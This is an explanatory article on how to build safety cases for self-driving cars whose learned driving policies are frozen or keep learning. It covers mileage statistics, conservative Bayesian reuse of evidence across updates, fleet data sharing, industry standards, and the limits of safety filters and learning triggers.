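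When a monitor reaches its limit, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may restrict where the car drives, retrain the model, or do both. But changes in data as complex as camera images are hard to detect, and the car often has no correct answer to compare with its output.

Transfer assurance covers only offline retraining, and Picardi and colleagues say they have no strategy yet for partly reassessing a model that learns incrementally. AMLAS also focuses on offline supervised learning, although another team has applied it to an RL system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The York work therefore supports a cycle of frozen releases. It provides no complete method for building a safety case for a car that learns on board, though it doesn't prove that a valid one is impossible.

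### How many miles one version needs

Road miles are also evidence about the version that drove them. Let p be the probability of an event, such as a fatal crash, in any one mile. If p is constant and the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without an event is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is the event rate per mile, the probability of driving n miles without an event falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate after n event-free miles is about 3/n. A higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no events over that distance. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

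To show that it has fewer than one event per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one. A single event raises the requirement to about 474 million. The often-quoted figure of 275 million comes from a RAND Corporation study that used the slightly higher American fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet drives 8 million miles between updates. If no events occur, the miles driven on one version support only a claim of less than one event per 2.7 million miles. If the company released an update every month, collecting 300 million miles would take more than three years, and by then 37 updates would have replaced the first version. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on a safety architecture for automated vehicles, also objects to mileage as evidence because any change to the code invalidates the statistics.

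A car that learned after every ten-mile trip would be in a far worse position. Ten miles without an event would show only that a version averages fewer than about one event every four miles.

Rates of common events can be estimated from fewer miles. If the fleet had 80 minor collisions in 8 million miles, engineers would know that version's minor collision rate to within roughly a fifth, and could detect a large rise after an update. But they would need other evidence to show that fewer minor collisions mean fewer deaths, because an update could prevent many parking scrapes and still cause a rare high-speed crash.

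### When older miles may count

Discarding all earlier miles after every update wastes information, while counting them all means assuming that the update did no harm. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and elsewhere have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to find a defensible middle position. Bayesian inference starts with a belief about the event rate and revises it as data arrive. In the conservative form, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable possibility that fits those beliefs.

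Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with a single version. Suppose an assessor is θ (theta) confident before road testing that the car meets a strict design goal g, and wants to show that its rate is below a looser limit p. After n event-free miles, the confidence is at least

θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

The second term in the denominator represents the least favourable case, in which a car that misses the goal is only just over the limit and so hard to tell from a safe one. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human fatality rate and g at a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million event-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that the car is within the limit. With 10% prior confidence, the car needs 476 million, far more than RAND's figure. The prior confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem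 that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning.

Next, suppose version A has driven 69 million event-free miles and version B replaces it. The calculation now also needs the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A. If B is our hypothetical release with 8 million event-free miles, the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives these results:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Resulting confidence that B meets the limit | Miles B needs for 95% confidence |
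|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.4% | none |
| 99% | 94.4% | about 19 million |
| 80% | 75.4% | about 170 million |

B needs 19 million miles if the doubt about the update is 1%, and more miles than A did if the doubt is 20%, despite A's good record. At 20%, the calculation gives 90% confidence that A meets the strict goal directly, but only 80% confidence that B is no worse than A. A very long clean record for A can even increase the miles B needs. It makes A more likely to be exceptionally safe, but this does not help in the least favourable case, where B is much worse.

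An update can break the assumption that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the losses in ContinualDrive are a reason to doubt it. A company could try to justify 99% confidence in that assumption with regression tests and an analysis of what changed, but it cannot claim this figure just because it intended an improvement.

Older evidence is easier to reuse when the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving, where adverse situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving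 adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work.

### Evidence shared across a fleet

A fleet's average accident rate can hide large differences between cars, because some drive mostly in harder conditions. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, also from City St George's, treats accident rates separately for each driving condition. Each car reports its miles and accidents in each condition to the manufacturer, which combines the reports and sends the results back. The car then weights the shared accident rates by how often it drives in each condition.

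For a single condition, Popov's invented example uses the estimate

accidents per mile = (a + observed accidents)/(a + b + observed miles)

where a and b express the initial belief. In the most dangerous condition, a = 2 and b = 299, which gives an unrealistically high 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. A car that adds its own seven accident-free miles lowers this only to 6.5. If it uses the fleet's 127 accident-free miles in that condition, the estimate falls to 4.7.

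An individual car's expected risk can rise even if no car has an accident. With Popov's inputs, every car starts with an overall average of 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles. After each car drives another 100 miles, the average falls to 1.9 for a car that drove only seven of those miles in the worst condition, but rises to 2.6 for one that drove 45 of them in that condition.

Sharing data in this way assumes that all the cars have the same accident rate in the same condition. This is reasonable if they run the same software. If each car had learned its own policy, one car's safe miles in the rain would be little evidence of another's safety. Popov doesn't model software updates. After an update, a manufacturer could probably still use its data on how often each car meets rain or heavy traffic, but it would have to reconsider the accident rates.

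Popov's method also treats the accident rate in each condition as separate, so evidence about motorways doesn't change the estimate for cities. He acknowledges that a change in driving policy could affect several conditions at once. Retraining a shared network is such a change, so the separate estimates could all become too optimistic together.

### What engineers gain from freezing

Freezing the policy lets engineers identify the policy that produced each test result, so the safety case covers one fixed policy. Maps and learned settings can still change, so the test record has to include them too.

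Freezing a policy also makes tests repeatable. If a frozen policy fails in a simulated junction, another engineer can run the same version with the same inputs and random numbers and should see the same failure. If the policy keeps learning, the second run may test a different version, and a pass could mean either that the fault was rare or that the policy has changed.

After an accident involving a car with frozen software, investigators can replay the car's sensor data through the version it was running, then through earlier releases to find when the fault first appeared. A car that keeps learning could save its parameters after every update, but the manufacturer would have to search a separate history for each car.

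Rollback is more useful when the older version has its own safety case. A learning car can restore its factory parameters, which may be a sensible fallback, but the fleet may have little recent experience with that version, and the roads may have changed since engineers tested it.

Freezing a policy makes its faults easier to find and describe, but it does not make the policy safe. The company still has to monitor its cars and act on what it finds.

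### When the roads change

The main objection to freezing is that the safety case can become wrong even though the policy stays the same. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a component that classifies objects with 87% accuracy and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, so it misclassifies one about every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every hour, the errors come about every 7.7 hours, and the risk is ten times higher even though the accuracy test is still valid.

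A tested update may not arrive as soon as supporters of freezing might claim. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, interviewed eight specialists from the car industry. They report that before changing a safety-related function, a carmaker has to analyse which other parts the change affects. This takes so much time that companies may combine several changes into one release, which delays both the improvements and the data that would show whether they work.

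Changing the function's scope takes longer still, because even a slightly different speed range requires a new or revised hazard analysis, which takes several weeks to months in practice. Retraining for the same task may avoid some of this work. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional network, and companies may have become faster since 2022. But Waymo's fixes for construction zones and school buses also took weeks, so a company has to demonstrate that it can release updates quickly.

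Learning on board could react sooner, but mainly to changes that one car can measure often. A car gets information about its steering in every bend, but it may meet a particular kind of dangerous lane closure only once in several years. Central learning has more data on rare hazards, so it will usually adapt to them sooner, even with a delay before each update is released. Until then, the company can keep its cars away from the affected roads.

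Delaying an update also causes avoidable crashes if the new version is safer. Suppose the current version has 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles and its replacement would have five. Waiting another 300 million miles would result in 15 more crashes than switching immediately. But if the replacement would actually have 20 crashes per 100 million miles, switching immediately would cause 30 extra crashes over the same distance. If these are the only two possibilities, switching immediately reduces expected crashes only when the replacement is more than two-thirds likely to be the safer version.

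A staged release avoids a choice between the two extremes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a small first deployment limits the risk. Each period of safe driving then supports a prediction for the next, and the company can expand the fleet as its confidence grows. This works best if the software stays the same during the stages, because after an update the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence of safety.

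Industry standards also expect manufacturers to maintain safety after release. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, requires an impact analysis before a change. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, and requires manufacturers to set up a process for monitoring cars in the field before they release a function. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework that adapts and extends those two standards to build safety claims about AI in vehicles.

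They describe UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, as a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that the standard encourages using operational evidence. These descriptions don't cover learning after release, so they don't show whether ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 requires a frozen policy. Under either standard's general approach, a manufacturer that wanted its cars to learn after release would need evidence for the resulting safety claims.

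### Learning within limits

A manufacturer could let a car learn some things and restrict the rest. The safety case would then need several claims in place of a claim about one fixed policy. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires engineers to consider *defeaters*, facts or arguments that would undermine a claim. For limited learning, the claims and their defeaters might be:

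| Claim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted parameter value is safe | Tests across the range of a physical setting, or a proof covering combinations of network weights | An unsafe combination inside the limits |
| The safety filter blocks dangerous actions | Tests with the worst actions the policy could propose | An undetected object or a road more slippery than the filter assumes |
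| Each change is of a kind assessed in advance | A precise description of permitted changes and a test that rejects bad results | Small changes that add up, or an approved training method that produces a bad policy |
| Monitoring reveals harmful learning | Known rates of missed faults and false alarms | A filter that hides the decline, or a fault too rare to measure |
| A trigger stops learning in time | Trials with deliberate faults and a tested version to restore | Harm before the trigger acts, or a car that stops learning but keeps the bad policy |

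With a fixed safety filter, miles driven earlier might remain useful as evidence of safety even as the driving policy learns. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if such a subsystem keeps the car's overall failure rate low and steady, assuming a constant rate may be an acceptable first approximation. They also warn that learning changes the failures the subsystem has to handle.

For example, suppose a filter catches 99% of plans that would hit a visible obstacle but none that would enter a closed lane. At first, the policy produces 100 obstacle errors and one lane error per million miles, so two errors get past the filter. After more learning, it produces 10 obstacle errors and five lane errors. The total before filtering has fallen from 101 to 15, but 5.1 errors now get past the filter. Engineers who still relied on the original rate of two per million miles would think the car was more than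 twice as safe as it was.

Monitoring also has to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. In their example, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice in 50,000 decisions. If the record gave only the total of four errors, an assessor could not rule out that all four were failures to intervene. Salako and Muhammad find that such incomplete data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

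Classifying the errors is difficult because an intervention changes what happens next. If the filter brakes and the car stops safely, braking may still have been unnecessary. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and their estimate depends on how they model the car and the people around it. If that model is wrong, the car could learn to ignore a useful warning.

Even with perfect records, a trigger may react too slowly for a car that learns on its own. Suppose a safety filter normally makes one correction per 1,000 miles, and harmful learning doubles that rate. The trigger stops the car's learning if the filter makes at least five corrections in a 1,000-mile block. If corrections occur independently, an unaffected car reaches this limit by chance in 0.4% of blocks, and the affected car reaches it in only 5%. The affected car would drive about 19,000 miles on average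 before the trigger stopped its learning.

Lowering the limit to three corrections would reduce this to about 3,000 miles, but it would also stop learning in 8% of healthy cars every 1,000 miles. A fleet running one shared version would show the same fault much sooner, because every car's corrections would count towards the same total.
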